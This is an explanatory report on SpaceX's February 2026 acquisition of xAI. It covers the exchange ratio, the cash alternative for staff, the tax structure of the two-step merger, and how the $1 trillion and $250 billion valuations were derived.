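# The SpaceX–xAI Merger of February 2026: Deal Terms and Record Size

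## What did SpaceX and xAI agree in February 2026?

On 2 February 2026, the rocket and satellite company SpaceX acquired xAI, the artificial intelligence company that makes the Grok chatbot and owns the social network X. Elon Musk controlled both companies. SpaceX paid in its own shares, though a limited group of xAI shareholders could choose cash. The deal valued SpaceX at about $1 trillion and xAI at about $250 billion. Reuters ranked it as the largest merger or acquisition ever, ahead of Vodafone's takeover of the German company Mannesmann in 2000 (*SpaceX acquires xAI in record-setting deal*, KSL).

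### The two companies

SpaceX, founded in 2002, is known for its rockets but gets most of its revenue from selling internet access. *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing, reports results for each business. The Space segment launches Falcon rockets and is developing the much larger Starship. In 2025 it had revenue of $4.1 billion and an operating loss of $0.7 billion, after spending $3.0 billion on Starship research and development. The Connectivity segment is mainly Starlink, a satellite internet service with about 10.3 million subscribers at the end of March 2026. In 2025 the segment had revenue of $11.4 billion and an operating profit of $4.4 billion.

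Musk founded xAI in 2023. It trains Grok, a family of large language models, in data centres in and around Memphis, Tennessee. SpaceX bought X.AI Holdings Corp., a Nevada corporation that held both the AI business and X, formerly Twitter. The two businesses together had revenue of $3.2 billion and an operating loss of $6.4 billion in 2025.

xAI had acquired X on 28 March 2025 for $33 billion, all in xAI stock, according to *Elon Musk's SpaceX buys xAI in stunning deal valued at $1.25 trillion* (Gerut, 2026). An investor who owned part of X at the start of 2025 and kept the stake therefore went through two share swaps in about ten months, first into xAI and then into SpaceX. None of the three companies had a public share price at the time.

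Musk was chief executive of both SpaceX and xAI, and three months after the merger he held 85.1 percent of the votes in SpaceX. Accountants treat companies controlled by the same person as under "common control", so SpaceX restated its past accounts as if it had already owned xAI and X. Its reported results for 2025 therefore include xAI's losses, although it bought xAI in 2026.

### From first report to closing

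The talks first became public on 29 January, when Wang and Roulette (2026) reported for Reuters, in *Musk’s SpaceX in merger talks with xAI ahead of planned IPO*, that the companies were discussing a share swap. The swap would come before SpaceX's initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. They relied on one person with knowledge of the talks and on two Nevada corporate filings, which showed that two companies had been set up there on 21 January with SpaceX's chief financial officer, Bret Johnsen, in charge. Reuters could not establish the deal's value or timing, and its source cautioned that the parties had not signed a final agreement.

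A day later, Bloomberg's *Elon Musk’s SpaceX Said to Consider Merger With Tesla or xAI* (2026) reported that SpaceX was considering a merger with Tesla, Musk's electric car company, as an alternative. But on Saturday 31 January, SpaceX and xAI signed a contract to merge. SpaceX's *Agreement and Plan of Merger and Reorganization* (2026) set the closing, when the merger takes legal effect, for Monday 2 February. The merger closed as scheduled, and Musk announced it that day.

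The deal closed two days after it was signed, which is very fast for its size. The closing conditions were light. Shareholders of both companies had to approve, no law or court order could block the deal, and neither business could suffer a serious setback before closing. Regulatory clearance was not listed as a separate condition.

The merger used the two Nevada companies in two steps. The first company, K2 Merger Sub Inc., merged into xAI, making xAI a subsidiary of SpaceX. Immediately afterwards, xAI merged into the second, K2 Merger Sub 2 LLC, which took the name X.AI Holdings LLC. The parties intended the two steps to count as a single "reorganization" under US tax law, in which shareholders who swap shares for shares generally owe no income tax on the swap. The business took the public name SpaceXAI in July 2026, as Pulse 2.0 (2026) reported.

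### The stated reason and the reported one

Musk justified the merger in a memo on SpaceX's website, arguing that AI needs more electricity and cooling than the Earth can conveniently supply, so the data centres should go into orbit. "Global electricity demand for AI simply cannot be met with terrestrial solutions," he wrote, in a passage that Gerut quoted. SpaceX would build and launch satellites that carry AI chips and run on near-constant sunlight, and xAI would supply the AI. SatNews' *xAI joins SpaceX to Accelerate Humanity’s Future* (2026) reports that SpaceX had applied to the US communications regulator for permission to launch such a system the Friday before the announcement; Scientific American put its possible size at one million satellites. According to Telecompetitor's *SpaceX acquires xAI as Musk eyes space based data centers*, the memo said that each ton of satellite would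 provide 100 kilowatts of computing power and that launches would add 100 gigawatts a year, which works out at a million tons a year. That is roughly 135 times the total mass SpaceX says it had put into orbit up to March 2026, about 7,400 metric tons. The company expects to deploy the first of these satellites in 2028 at the earliest. Wang and Roulette noted that analysts and some industry executives doubted whether the energy savings would justify the cost of adapting the hardware for space.

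Outside reporters put more weight on xAI's finances. Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) described a company with billions of dollars of debt, well-funded rivals and little revenue, much of it from Musk's other businesses. The figures SpaceX later published support this reading. Without the AI segment, SpaceX would have made an operating profit of about $3.8 billion in 2025; with it, the group made an operating loss of $2.6 billion. The AI segment spent $12.7 billion that year on data centres and other capital investment, more than the rocket and satellite businesses combined. Separately, it had leased computing equipment under three agreements with total payments of about $20.2 billion, which SpaceX or one of its subsidiaries now guarantees. xAI still had cash in February, having raised $20 billion from investors only weeks before. But the segment's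 capital spending reached $7.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, a pace that would use up $20 billion in less than eight months.

The two reasons are compatible, since a company that wants to build data centres in orbit also has to pay for them. But the satellites were at least two years away when the companies signed, while the bills for Memphis were already arriving. The need for finance is therefore the more likely explanation for why the merger happened in February 2026, before the IPO, though this is an inference from the accounts, because Musk did not give it as a reason. That need may have eased since. Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) noted that by May SpaceX had a contract to supply computing power to the AI developer Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month. Over a full year, that would be more than four times the AI segment's 2025 revenue.

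### The headline terms

The announcement gave no price, and *xAI Blasts Off*, an article on the website of the education company DeepLearning.AI, listed the terms as undisclosed, which officially they were. The figures public in February came from unnamed sources. One told Reuters the exchange ratio and the cash price, which Wang reported on the day of the closing in *SpaceX, xAI set share exchange ratio at 0.1433, source says*. The valuations of $1 trillion and $250 billion also came from an unnamed person, in the Reuters story that KSL carried, and another put the price of a SpaceX share at about $527.

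Firmer evidence came more than three months later, when the merger agreement was published as an exhibit to SpaceX's IPO filing. SpaceX had filed confidentially on 1 April, and the filing became public on 20 May, as Axios reported that day.

| Term | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange ratio | 0.1433 SpaceX shares per xAI share | Merger agreement |
| Cash alternative, for some holders | $75.46 per xAI share | Merger agreement |
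| Price of one SpaceX share | $526.59 | Merger agreement |
| Value of SpaceX | about $1 trillion | Unnamed source, via Reuters |
| Value of xAI | about $250 billion | Unnamed source, via Reuters |

These figures are as of February. On 4 May SpaceX split each common share into five, so later per-share figures look quite different.

The leaks gave the right numbers but were imprecise about some details. Wang's source described "some xAI executives" choosing cash, but the contract offered that choice to a much wider group of current and former staff, contractors and directors. Gerut, citing Bloomberg, gave $526.59 as the price of an xAI share, but that was the price of a SpaceX share. An xAI share was worth 0.1433 of a SpaceX share, or $75.46, the same as the cash alternative.

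### How a merger in shares works

In an all-stock deal, the buyer pays with new shares in itself. In an invented example, Alder has 80 million shares and is buying Birch, which has 100 million. They agree that an Alder share is worth $10 and a Birch share $2, which values Alder at $800 million and Birch at $200 million. The exchange ratio is $2 divided by $10, or 0.2, so each Birch share becomes a fifth of an Alder share. Alder issues 20 million new shares to Birch's owners, who then hold 20 percent of Alder's 100 million shares. Alder's original shareholders keep their 80 million shares, but they now own 80 percent of a larger company instead of all of a smaller one.

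The *deal value* is the value of the company that Alder bought, $200 million. The *combined value* is what the two companies are worth together, $1 billion. For SpaceX and xAI, the deal value is about $250 billion and the combined value about $1.25 trillion. February's headlines often led with the combined value, as Gerut's did, but four fifths of that figure was the value of SpaceX itself, not an amount paid for xAI.

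A private company's shares have no market price, so its valuation is usually the price per share in the most recent sale multiplied by the total number of shares, most of which did not change hands. SpaceX's last valuation before the merger, $800 billion, came from a sale of shares by insiders. xAI's was $230 billion, from its January 2026 funding round, according to Wang and Roulette. Investors in that round put in $20 billion, so a purchase of less than a tenth of the company set the value for all of it.

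The merger valued SpaceX a quarter above those marks and xAI about 9 percent above them, and no outside buyer had to pay the new prices. In a share swap between two private companies, the ratio decides who owns what, and the dollar figures are more like labels. If Alder and Birch had valued their shares at $20 and $4, the ratio would still be 0.2, and Birch's owners would still get 20 million Alder shares and 20 percent of the company, but the deal value would double to $400 million. A cash buyer would have to pay twice as much money at the doubled price.

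The dollar prices mattered in practice because SpaceX offered $75.46 in cash per xAI share to holders who could choose cash. Everyone else would receive a fixed number of SpaceX shares, regardless of their later price. Rankings of the largest mergers still go by the deal's dollar value, so they compare the $250 billion with the Mannesmann takeover.

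## How was an xAI share turned into SpaceX shares?

An investor with 10,000 xAI shares received 1,433 SpaceX shares in the merger. The SpaceX shares were worth about $754,600 at the agreed price of $526.59 each, the same as 10,000 xAI shares at $75.46 each. When SpaceX split its stock five for one in May, the 1,433 shares became 7,165.

Ordinary shares needed no further calculation, but xAI had issued eight classes of stock and had also promised shares to people who did not own them yet. Employees held options and stock units, a few investors held warrants, and some buyers in its last funding round had signed but not paid. The contract had a rule for each group. Nearly all the rules used the ratio of 0.1433, but they differed in the voting rights of the new shares, the direction of rounding and how tax was handled.

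### Two mergers on one day

Of the two mergers in SpaceX's agreement with xAI, only the first changed what xAI's shareholders owned.

When K2 Merger Sub Inc. merged into xAI, every existing xAI share became a right to receive SpaceX shares or, for some holders, cash. SpaceX's shares in K2 Merger Sub converted one for one into new xAI shares, which made SpaceX xAI's only shareholder.

The second merger moved xAI into the limited liability company (LLC) that became X.AI Holdings LLC. It eliminated those new xAI shares without payment because SpaceX owned both companies.

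Keeping the target in a subsidiary can protect the buyer. Gary Simon, a corporate attorney at Hughes Hubbard & Reed, explained in an article carried by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC that a target's earlier liabilities do not necessarily pass to the parent in such a deal. But a parent can still choose to take on a subsidiary's obligations, and the SpaceX group has guaranteed xAI's equipment leases. The article therefore overstates the protection when it describes SpaceX as free of xAI's past contracts, lawsuits and debts.

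One merger would have been enough to make xAI a subsidiary. The reason for the second was tax.

### Why shareholders could put off the tax

US tax law normally treats a swap of shares as a sale. Someone who paid $20 for an xAI share and exchanged it for SpaceX stock worth $75.46 would have a taxable gain of $55.46 but no cash from the swap to pay the tax. The exception for reorganizations, which section 368(a) of the Internal Revenue Code defines, postpones the tax until shareholders sell the new shares. Their original cost carries over to those shares. If the investor with 10,000 xAI shares had paid $200,000 for them, that cost would be spread across 1,433 SpaceX shares, and the investor would later owe tax on anything above about $139.57 per share.

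Several kinds of merger can qualify, and the law limits cash more tightly in some than in others. If the target survives as the buyer's subsidiary, the buyer generally has to acquire at least 80 percent of it in exchange for its own voting stock. If the target merges directly into the buyer, cash can make up more than half of the price. A buyer can also do the first kind of merger and then merge the surviving target into itself. Revenue Ruling 2001-46, which the US tax authority issued in 2001, treats the two steps as one direct merger if they belong to a single plan. In one of the ruling's examples, the target's shareholders receive 30 percent of the price in cash.

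The merger agreement cites this ruling by number. xAI merged into an LLC rather than into SpaceX itself, but income tax law ordinarily disregards an LLC with a single owner, so for tax purposes the merger counts as one into SpaceX.

The parties did not record why they wanted the looser test. A likely reason is that SpaceX was offering cash to xAI's current and former staff and would not know until 27 February how many would take it. The order of the two steps also limited the tax risk. If the transaction failed to qualify, the first merger would generally count as a purchase of shares, so the shareholders would owe tax but xAI would not. If xAI had instead merged directly into the LLC and the merger had failed to qualify, both could have owed tax.

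SpaceX and xAI promised to use their "reasonable best efforts" to secure this tax treatment and to report the deal to the tax authorities on that basis, but closing did not depend on a lawyer's opinion or an official ruling that the treatment would apply. An ordinary shareholder who took stock would pay tax only on selling the SpaceX shares. People who chose cash had a taxable payment, and employees whose stock units paid out owed tax on them as wages. The MEXC article described the ordinary shareholder's treatment as if it applied to anyone with xAI shares.

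### One ratio for every class of stock

xAI's classes differed in voting power and in the rights that investors had negotiated in each funding round. The merger agreement sorted them into "high vote" and "low vote" stock and applied the same ratio to both.

| xAI stock | Shares in issue on 30 January 2026 | Converted into |
|---|---|---|
| Class A common | 1,019.0 million | SpaceX Class A |
| Limited Voting common | 7.1 million | SpaceX Class A |
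| Series B preferred | 584.9 million | SpaceX Class A |
| Series C preferred | 277.1 million | SpaceX Class A |
| Series D preferred | 174.8 million | SpaceX Class A |
| Series E preferred | 254.2 million | SpaceX Class A |
| Class B common | 123.9 million | SpaceX Class B |
| Series A preferred | 750.0 million | SpaceX Class B |

A SpaceX Class A share carries one vote and a Class B share carries ten, according to SpaceX's prospectus. Class B holders also elect a majority of the board. The two classes have equal claims to dividends and to whatever is left if the company is wound up. Class B holders can convert their shares to Class A one for one at any time, and most sales convert them automatically. High-vote xAI stock therefore gave its owners more control over SpaceX but no more money.

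The single ratio also applied to both common and preferred stock, so xAI's preferred shareholders received SpaceX common stock at the same rate as employees with ordinary shares. Venture investors usually buy preferred shares, which typically give them the right to get their money back before common shareholders receive anything in a sale or liquidation. Giving up that right probably cost the early investors little, since it matters mainly when a company is worth less than its investors put in. It mattered more to Series E investors, who had paid the most recent price and whose shares could fall the least before they lost money.

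At 0.1433 SpaceX shares per xAI share, the 3.19 billion xAI shares in the table convert to about 457 million SpaceX shares before the split, made up of 332 million Class A and 125 million Class B. Apart from rounding, that is the most SpaceX could have issued for them. The actual number was smaller because some shareholders took cash and SpaceX already owned some xAI stock. The merger cancelled that stock without payment, since SpaceX would otherwise have issued shares to itself. The agreement does not say how much xAI stock SpaceX held, so the exact number of new shares can't be calculated from the table.

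SpaceX issued no fractional shares. It added up the shares each shareholder was due and rounded the total up to the next whole share. The investor with 10,000 xAI shares was due exactly 1,433, but one with 10,001 was due 1,433.1433 and received 1,434. Someone with a single xAI share worth $75.46 would have received a whole SpaceX share worth $526.59. Because SpaceX rounded each holder's total, nobody could collect extra shares by splitting a holding across several certificates, and the rounding added less than one share per shareholder.

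About 44.7 million xAI shares were restricted, meaning their owners could still lose them if they didn't meet the vesting conditions, for example by leaving too soon. All but 106,716 of these were Class B. The restricted shares became restricted SpaceX shares with the same vesting conditions. Some owners had earlier made an 83(b) election under US tax law, choosing to pay tax when they received the shares rather than when the restrictions ended. They had 30 days to file a new election for their SpaceX shares.

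Under Nevada law, a shareholder who had not consented to the merger could also turn down the SpaceX shares and demand the "fair value" of the xAI stock in cash. The two sides would have to agree on that amount, or a court would set it. X.AI Holdings had to notify shareholders of this right within ten days of the first merger.

Under the agreement, the ratio would also have changed to keep the same economic result if SpaceX or xAI had split its stock in the two days between signing and closing. The May split came three months after closing, so it did not affect the ratio. By then, former xAI shareholders held SpaceX stock, and the split turned each SpaceX share into five. One old xAI share therefore became 0.7165 of a SpaceX share, measured in today's shares.

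### Options, stock units and warrants

An option gives its holder the right to buy a share at a fixed exercise price. On 30 January, xAI had options outstanding on about 31 million shares. SpaceX took over both the vested and unvested options and kept their vesting terms. The number of shares under each option had to shrink in line with the exchange ratio, and the exercise price had to rise in proportion.

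A hypothetical employee with options on 10,000 xAI shares at $10 each would receive options on 1,433 SpaceX shares (10,000 × 0.1433) at $69.79 each ($10 ÷ 0.1433). Before the merger, the options were worth $654,600 if exercised at once, since each xAI share was worth $65.46 more than its exercise price. Afterwards, each SpaceX share was worth $456.80 more than its exercise price, so the options were worth $654,594, about $6 less.

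The loss comes from rounding. For options, SpaceX rounded the number of shares down and the exercise price up, whereas it rounded in shareholders' favour. The agreement ties the conversion to the tax rules for stock options, under which a replacement option must not be worth more on exercise than the old one. Rounding in the employee's favour could have broken that rule and removed the option's tax advantages.

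A restricted stock unit is a promise to deliver a share once the holder has met certain conditions, usually a period of employment. xAI had about 82.5 million outstanding. Unvested units became SpaceX units on the same conditions, with the number rounded up. Units that had vested by 27 February became SpaceX shares at the usual ratio, unless the holder asked for cash. SpaceX had to deliver the shares by that date.

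Employees owed tax on these deliveries, unlike ordinary shareholders in the exchange. SpaceX shares had no public market in February, so employees could not easily sell some to raise the money. Under the agreement, they could send cash by 25 February, or SpaceX would withhold enough shares to cover the tax, valuing each at $526.59. At a hypothetical tax rate of 40 percent, an employee due 1,433 shares would have had about 573 withheld.

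Many of these awards were no longer outstanding when SpaceX went public. SpaceX's *Form S-8 Registration Statement* (2026), which registers shares for its employee plans, lists what remained on 12 June. Options from xAI's plans covered about 5.9 million post-split shares, down from about 22.2 million in January, adjusted for the split. Stock units under the old xAI and X plans covered 34.6 million, down from about 59.1 million on the same basis. The rest had turned into shares or cash, or had lapsed when people left, but the filing does not give a breakdown. Units covering 5.8 million of the remaining shares came from a plan that X had set up in 2023, before xAI bought X.

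Warrants resemble options, but companies usually issue them to investors or lenders. xAI's warrants covered only 54,705 shares. They were exercised automatically and without cash in the first merger, so holders paid the exercise price by giving up some of the shares they were due. The remaining xAI shares converted at 0.1433 like any others. Even if the exercise price had been zero, the warrants would have produced fewer than 8,000 SpaceX shares.

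SpaceX also took over a performance award that xAI had granted to Musk in November 2025, which had its own terms.

### Tesla's $2 billion

In January 2026, Tesla agreed to buy $2 billion of preferred stock in Series E, xAI's last funding round before the merger, but it received SpaceX stock instead. DEAC's *Tesla’s $2 Billion xAI Investment Redirected to SpaceX Through Merger* (2026), which summarises SpaceX's IPO filing, reports that the purchase depended on regulatory approvals. These had not all been granted when the merger closed on 2 February, so Tesla still had only a contract to buy xAI shares. That day, Fortune (2026) cited the investment and Tesla's 2025 sale of $430 million of battery systems to xAI as examples of how money circulates among Musk's businesses.

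The merger agreement has a separate clause for investors who had committed to buy xAI shares that had not yet been issued. As of 30 January, these commitments covered 35.1 million Series E shares. The merger turned each commitment into a right to buy SpaceX Class A stock, at 0.1433 of a share for every Series E share. The buyer still had to pay the full cash price in the original contract. Tesla therefore still owed $2 billion, but for SpaceX shares instead of xAI shares.

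Tesla paid in March, once it had the approvals. Its first-quarter *Form 10-Q* (2026) describes the investment as SpaceX common stock, "formerly a preferred share investment in xAI". By 1 May, Tesla held 18,990,195 Class A shares, counted after the split, according to SpaceX's prospectus.

Tesla's price per share can be calculated from that number. Before the split, Tesla held 3,798,039 SpaceX shares. At $75.46 each, $2 billion buys 26,504,108 shares of Series E stock, which convert to exactly 3,798,039 SpaceX shares when multiplied by 0.1433 and rounded up. Tesla therefore almost certainly paid $75.46 per xAI share, the same price the merger used for xAI stock and for the cash alternative. This also means Tesla accounted for about three quarters of the Series E shares that investors had committed to buy but not yet received.

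Tesla had agreed to take a direct preferred stake in xAI, an AI developer. It ended up with common stock in SpaceX, where rockets and satellites accounted for four fifths of the company's value, based on the merger's figures. Tesla's stake was about 0.15 percent of all SpaceX shares before the IPO.

Accounting rules presume that Tesla has significant influence over SpaceX, despite its small stake, because Musk is chief executive of both companies. Tesla chose to report the stake at its current value, which it put at $2.002 billion on 31 March, the same amount it had spent. Any later change in that value counts towards Tesla's quarterly profit or loss, even if Tesla sells no shares.

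## Who could take $75.46 in cash instead?

Anyone who had worked for xAI, except Elon Musk, could choose $75.46 in cash for each qualifying xAI share instead of 0.1433 of a SpaceX share. Outside investors could not. SpaceX's accounts give two figures for the cash paid, $2.4 billion and $2.9 billion, each about 1 percent of the price of xAI.

### Who qualified

Under SpaceX's merger agreement, every "service provider" could choose the cash, meaning any current or former employee, contractor, consultant or director of xAI or its subsidiaries. This was a much wider group than the "some xAI executives" that Wang's source had mentioned.

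X was one of the subsidiaries, so its current and former staff qualified if they held xAI stock. When xAI bought X in March 2025, each X common share became 2.776 xAI shares. A former X employee with 1,000 X shares therefore received 2,776 xAI shares, and in February 2026 could exchange them for $209,477 in cash or 398 SpaceX shares.

The definition excluded Musk and the Elon Musk Revocable Trust by name. It also covered only individuals, which ruled out the funds and companies that had invested in xAI. They could get cash from the merger only by dissenting under Nevada law.

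The parties gave no reason for offering cash to staff alone. But employees of private companies can rarely sell their shares when they want to, and SpaceX already bought back stock from its own staff occasionally. In the first quarter of 2025, it spent $508 million on shares from current and former employees and other holders. The cash option gave xAI's staff a similar chance to sell.

They could not cash in everything they owned, however.

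| Held by current or former staff | Cash on offer | Without a valid cash choice |
|---|---|---|
| Class A, Class B and Series A shares, no longer restricted | $75.46 per share | SpaceX shares |
| Vested options | $75.46 minus the exercise price, per option | SpaceX options |
| Vested stock units | $75.46 per unit | SpaceX shares |
| Limited Voting shares and Series B to E shares | None | SpaceX shares |
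| Restricted shares, unvested options and unvested units | None | SpaceX equivalents on the same vesting terms |

An employee who had bought Series E stock alongside the outside investors therefore had to take SpaceX shares for it, even if they took cash for Class A shares. Restricted stock qualified for cash if it had vested by the election deadline on 27 February, even if it was still unvested at the closing on 2 February.

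### Making the choice

Staff chose whether to take cash after the merger had closed. X.AI Holdings LLC, the SpaceX subsidiary that now held the business, had to send them an online form as soon as practicable. The completed form had to reach the company by 6 p.m. Pacific time on 27 February 2026, 25 days after the closing. Holders could take cash for all or part of their qualifying stock, and the agreement set no limit on the total SpaceX might have to pay.

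Holders could change or withdraw their choice until the deadline. Anyone who withdrew received SpaceX stock unless they submitted a new form in time. People who never replied or who filled in the form incorrectly also received stock by default, and neither SpaceX nor its subsidiary had to tell them about a mistake.

Holders of options and stock units received their cash through payroll, after tax, on the first regular payday at least ten business days after the deadline. Holders of stock units had to receive it by 15 March.

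### Why cash and stock were worth almost the same

The parties set the cash price at 0.1433 times the $526.59 SpaceX share price, so cash and SpaceX stock were worth the same on paper to someone with ordinary shares.

The cash and stock choices were nearly as close in value for options as for shares. For example, a former employee might have held 1,000 vested options, each giving the right to buy a $75.46 share at an exercise price of $20. The gain on each option would be $55.46, so the cash choice would pay $55,460 before tax.

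If the holder did not take cash, the same options became options on SpaceX stock. Multiplying 1,000 by 0.1433 gives 143.3, which SpaceX rounded down to 143. Dividing $20 by 0.1433 gives a new exercise price of $139.57, rounded up to the next cent. If exercised at once, each new option was worth $387.02, and all 143 were worth $55,344. That is $116 less than the cash, almost all of it because rounding down removed 0.3 of an option.

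This comparison includes only what the SpaceX options would be worth if exercised immediately, but their holder could also wait. If SpaceX shares rose, the former employee could still buy them at $139.57, and if they fell below that price, the employee could choose not to exercise. That made the options worth somewhat more than $55,344 to someone able to wait. Someone who needed the money had a good reason to prefer cash, because SpaceX stock had no public market in February and the old options' expiry terms still applied.

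Shareholders had a tax reason to prefer stock, since generally only the cash was taxable right away. Which choice paid better depended on SpaceX's later share price.

### Tax on stock units

Holders of stock units owed tax on them as wages whether they chose cash or stock. At an assumed tax rate of 40 percent, someone with 10,000 vested units who chose cash would receive $754,600 less $301,840 in tax, or $452,760. If they chose stock, SpaceX would withhold some of the shares for tax, valued at $526.59 each, leaving them about 860 shares worth roughly the same amount.

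Holders could pay all of the tax with their own money, or pay part of it and give up shares for the rest. The deadline for those using their own money was 25 February, two days before the deadline for choosing between cash and stock.

### The other route: dissenting under Nevada law

An outside investor who had not consented to the merger could still seek cash by using dissenters' rights to demand "fair value". Chambers' *Corporate M and A 2026* (2026), a legal guide, says that shareholders have this right in many Nevada mergers if they carefully follow a set procedure, but that a broad "market-out" exception limits it in practice. Such exceptions apply to publicly traded shares. xAI's shares were not publicly traded, so the exception should not have applied.

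The right covered Series B to E stock, which even employees could not exchange for $75.46. People who held only options or stock units could not use the right because they were not yet shareholders.

Under Nevada law, the company must notify shareholders, in this case by 12 February, and set a deadline 30 to 60 days after the notice for demanding payment. The company then has 30 days to pay what it considers fair value, with interest. A shareholder who thinks this is too little has 30 days to demand more. If the two sides still disagree, the company has 60 days to ask a court to set the value.

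Seeking a court valuation was riskier than taking the cash offer to staff. A Nevada court values the shares as they stood just before the merger, normally excluding any change caused by anticipation of the deal. It cannot reduce that value on the grounds that the holding is small or hard to sell. The result could be higher or lower than $75.46, and the shareholder might wait months for it. Anyone who withdrew or missed a required step would receive SpaceX shares on the ordinary merger terms, without interest.

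No xAI shareholder is publicly known to have used this route. SpaceX's accounts for the first quarter of 2026 describe the group's significant lawsuits, and none is a claim for the fair value of xAI stock. This is weak evidence, because SpaceX could have settled a small claim privately, and under the statutory timetable a dispute could have reached court as late as August, two months after the June prospectus.

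### How much cash SpaceX paid

SpaceX's prospectus gives two totals for the cash paid for xAI shares. A note on events after year-end in the audited 2025 accounts lists $2,947 million paid to holders of xAI common and preferred stock. The unaudited accounts for the first quarter of 2026 record $2,413 million, which SpaceX describes as a repurchase of shares from "eligible current and former xAI employees". The smaller figure is consistent with the cash flow statement, where total share repurchases of $4,346 million equal the $2,413 million plus $1,933 million of unrelated purchases.

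The notes that give these totals do not explain the $534 million difference. SpaceX may have counted only cash paid for shares as a repurchase and recorded some of the payments for options and stock units elsewhere, since those went through payroll.

The number of new SpaceX shares, a rough check, fits $2.9 billion better than $2.4 billion. All the xAI shares in issue on 30 January would have converted into about 457 million pre-split SpaceX shares. About 8 million of those would have gone to SpaceX for the roughly 55 million xAI Series D shares it owned, but the merger cancelled its holding. That leaves about 449 million, and SpaceX issued only 443.4 million. At $526.59 each, the missing 6 million shares would have been worth about $3.2 billion. That gap would include any dissenters' shares, and the share counts may have changed slightly before the closing, so the check cannot settle the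 matter.

The quarterly accounts also show what kind of stock people cashed in. Of the shares that SpaceX recorded as repurchased in the merger, about 20 million were Class B and 3 million Class A, counted after the split. At $105.32 each, the post-split equivalent of $526.59, those 23 million shares account for almost exactly $2,413 million. (The text of the same note gives 25.4 million shares, which would mean an average price of only $95.)

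Most of the recorded cash therefore went to holders of high-vote xAI stock, which converted into Class B. Companies usually reserve such stock for founders and other early insiders. Ordinary employees usually receive stock units, and almost all of xAI's were for Class A. The prospectus does not name the recipients, but Wang's source may have been more accurate about who took most of the cash than about who was eligible for it.

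### Was it an all-stock deal?

"All-stock" is a fair description of the price, though "almost entirely in stock" would be more accurate. On the larger total, cash made up about 1.2 percent of the $250 billion value of xAI, and shares or rights to shares made up the rest. The cash was still a large sum for SpaceX, whose cash balance fell by $8.5 billion in the first quarter, and it mattered a great deal to the people who could choose it.

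The difference can matter more in tax law. TaxProf Blog's *What the xAI Acquisition Means for a SpaceX IPO* (2026), published in March before the merger agreement became public, called the deal "all-stock" while noting that some employees had taken cash. It explained that in a B reorganization, one kind of tax-free acquisition, the buyer must pay only in its own voting stock. If SpaceX had used that form and funded the cash payment for even one employee's shares, the whole exchange could have lost its tax-free treatment.

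Under that form, it would have mattered whose money the employees received. TaxProf Blog cited reports that xAI had used its own money, which the rules allow as long as the buyer does not reimburse the target. The merger agreement partly supports those reports, since it made X.AI Holdings LLC responsible for payments for options and stock units. But it did not name the company that would pay for the shares, and SpaceX's group accounts combine the cash of both businesses.

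SpaceX and xAI did not need to settle that question. TaxProf Blog thought a B reorganization unlikely and suggested the deal was a two-step merger, which the agreement later confirmed. According to the article, cash could make up as much as 60 percent of the price under that structure, far more than SpaceX paid in cash.

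## How were SpaceX valued at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion?

The merger valued xAI at $75.46 a share, the same price investors had paid in its last funding round a few weeks earlier. It valued SpaceX at $526.59 a share, a quarter more than the price in its last known share sale. Multiplying these prices by the share counts in the merger agreement gives about $252 billion for xAI and $1,010 billion for SpaceX, which matches the rounded figures from Reuters' unnamed source.

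Outside investors had just paid xAI's price in cash, but no outside buyer is known to have paid SpaceX's price of $526.59 a share before the merger. SpaceX's rocket and satellite businesses made an operating profit, while xAI was losing about two dollars for every dollar of revenue.

### Counting xAI's shares

On 30 January 2026, the day before the companies signed, xAI had 3.191 billion shares in issue, according to SpaceX's merger agreement. At $75.46 each, they were worth $240.8 billion. A *fully diluted* count adds the shares that xAI had promised but not yet issued.

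| xAI on 30 January 2026 | Shares (millions) | Value at $75.46 |
|---|---|---|
| Shares in issue | 3,191.0 | $240.8 billion |
| Stock units | 82.5 | $6.2 billion |
| Series E shares committed but not yet issued | 35.1 | $2.7 billion |
| Options | 31.0 | $2.3 billion |
| Warrants | 0.1 | less than $0.01 billion |
| **Fully diluted total** | **3,339.7** | **$252.0 billion** |

This total would change slightly under different counting choices. It counts each option at the full share price, although the holder has to pay to exercise it. It also includes SpaceX's own 55 million xAI shares, worth about $4.1 billion, which the merger cancelled. Without those shares, xAI's value is $247.9 billion.

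The count omits a performance award that xAI granted Musk in November 2025. The award's first instalment was worth 1 percent of xAI once the company was valued at $213 billion, so it would add about $2.1 billion. All of these versions round to $250 billion.

### Where xAI's price came from

The issue prices of xAI's preferred stock appear in SpaceX's prospectus. The last of them, for Series E, is $75.46.

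| xAI funding round | Price per share | Merger price divided by price paid |
|---|---|---|
| Series A | $1.00 | 75.5 |
| Series B | $11.97 | 6.3 |
| Series C | $21.65 | 3.5 |
| Series D | $36.56 | 2.1 |
| Series E | $75.46 | 1.0 |

xAI had issued the first three series by the end of 2024. It sold Series D during 2025 and signed the Series E agreement on 19 December of the same year, so its price more than doubled in under twelve months. SpaceX was one of the investors that gained. Its 55 million Series D shares would have cost $2 billion at the issue price.

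The size of the Series E round can be calculated from the number of shares xAI authorised. By 30 January that number was 291,545,189, which at $75.46 each comes to $38 less than $22 billion. At the end of December it had been 265.0 million, or $20 billion. The increase matches the 26.5 million shares that Tesla's $2 billion would buy, so xAI appears to have enlarged a $20 billion round to make room for Tesla.

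Investors had paid for most of the round before the merger. They had put in $13.5 billion by the end of December and about $5.7 billion more by 30 January. A further $2.65 billion, including Tesla's share, was committed but unpaid.

The $230 billion valuation that Reuters reported for xAI's January round was almost certainly *pre-money*, meaning that it left out the cash the new investors brought. Without the Series E shares, xAI's fully diluted count falls to 3,050 million, worth $230.2 billion at $75.46 each. If so, the merger price is about 9 percent higher only because it includes that cash, as a *post-money* valuation does.

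xAI's shareholders received no premium over the price of the company's last funding round, so Series E investors exchanged their shares for SpaceX stock at the price they had paid.

### Counting SpaceX's shares

On 30 January, SpaceX had 659 million common shares and 135 million preferred shares. At $526.59 each, they would be worth only $418 billion, so simply adding up the shares does not produce the $1 trillion valuation.

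The preferred stock accounts for the missing value. SpaceX reports in its prospectus that each preferred share converts into fifty common shares after the May split, equivalent to ten before it. The 135 million preferred shares therefore counted as 1,347 million common shares, about 70 percent of the company's fully diluted shares.

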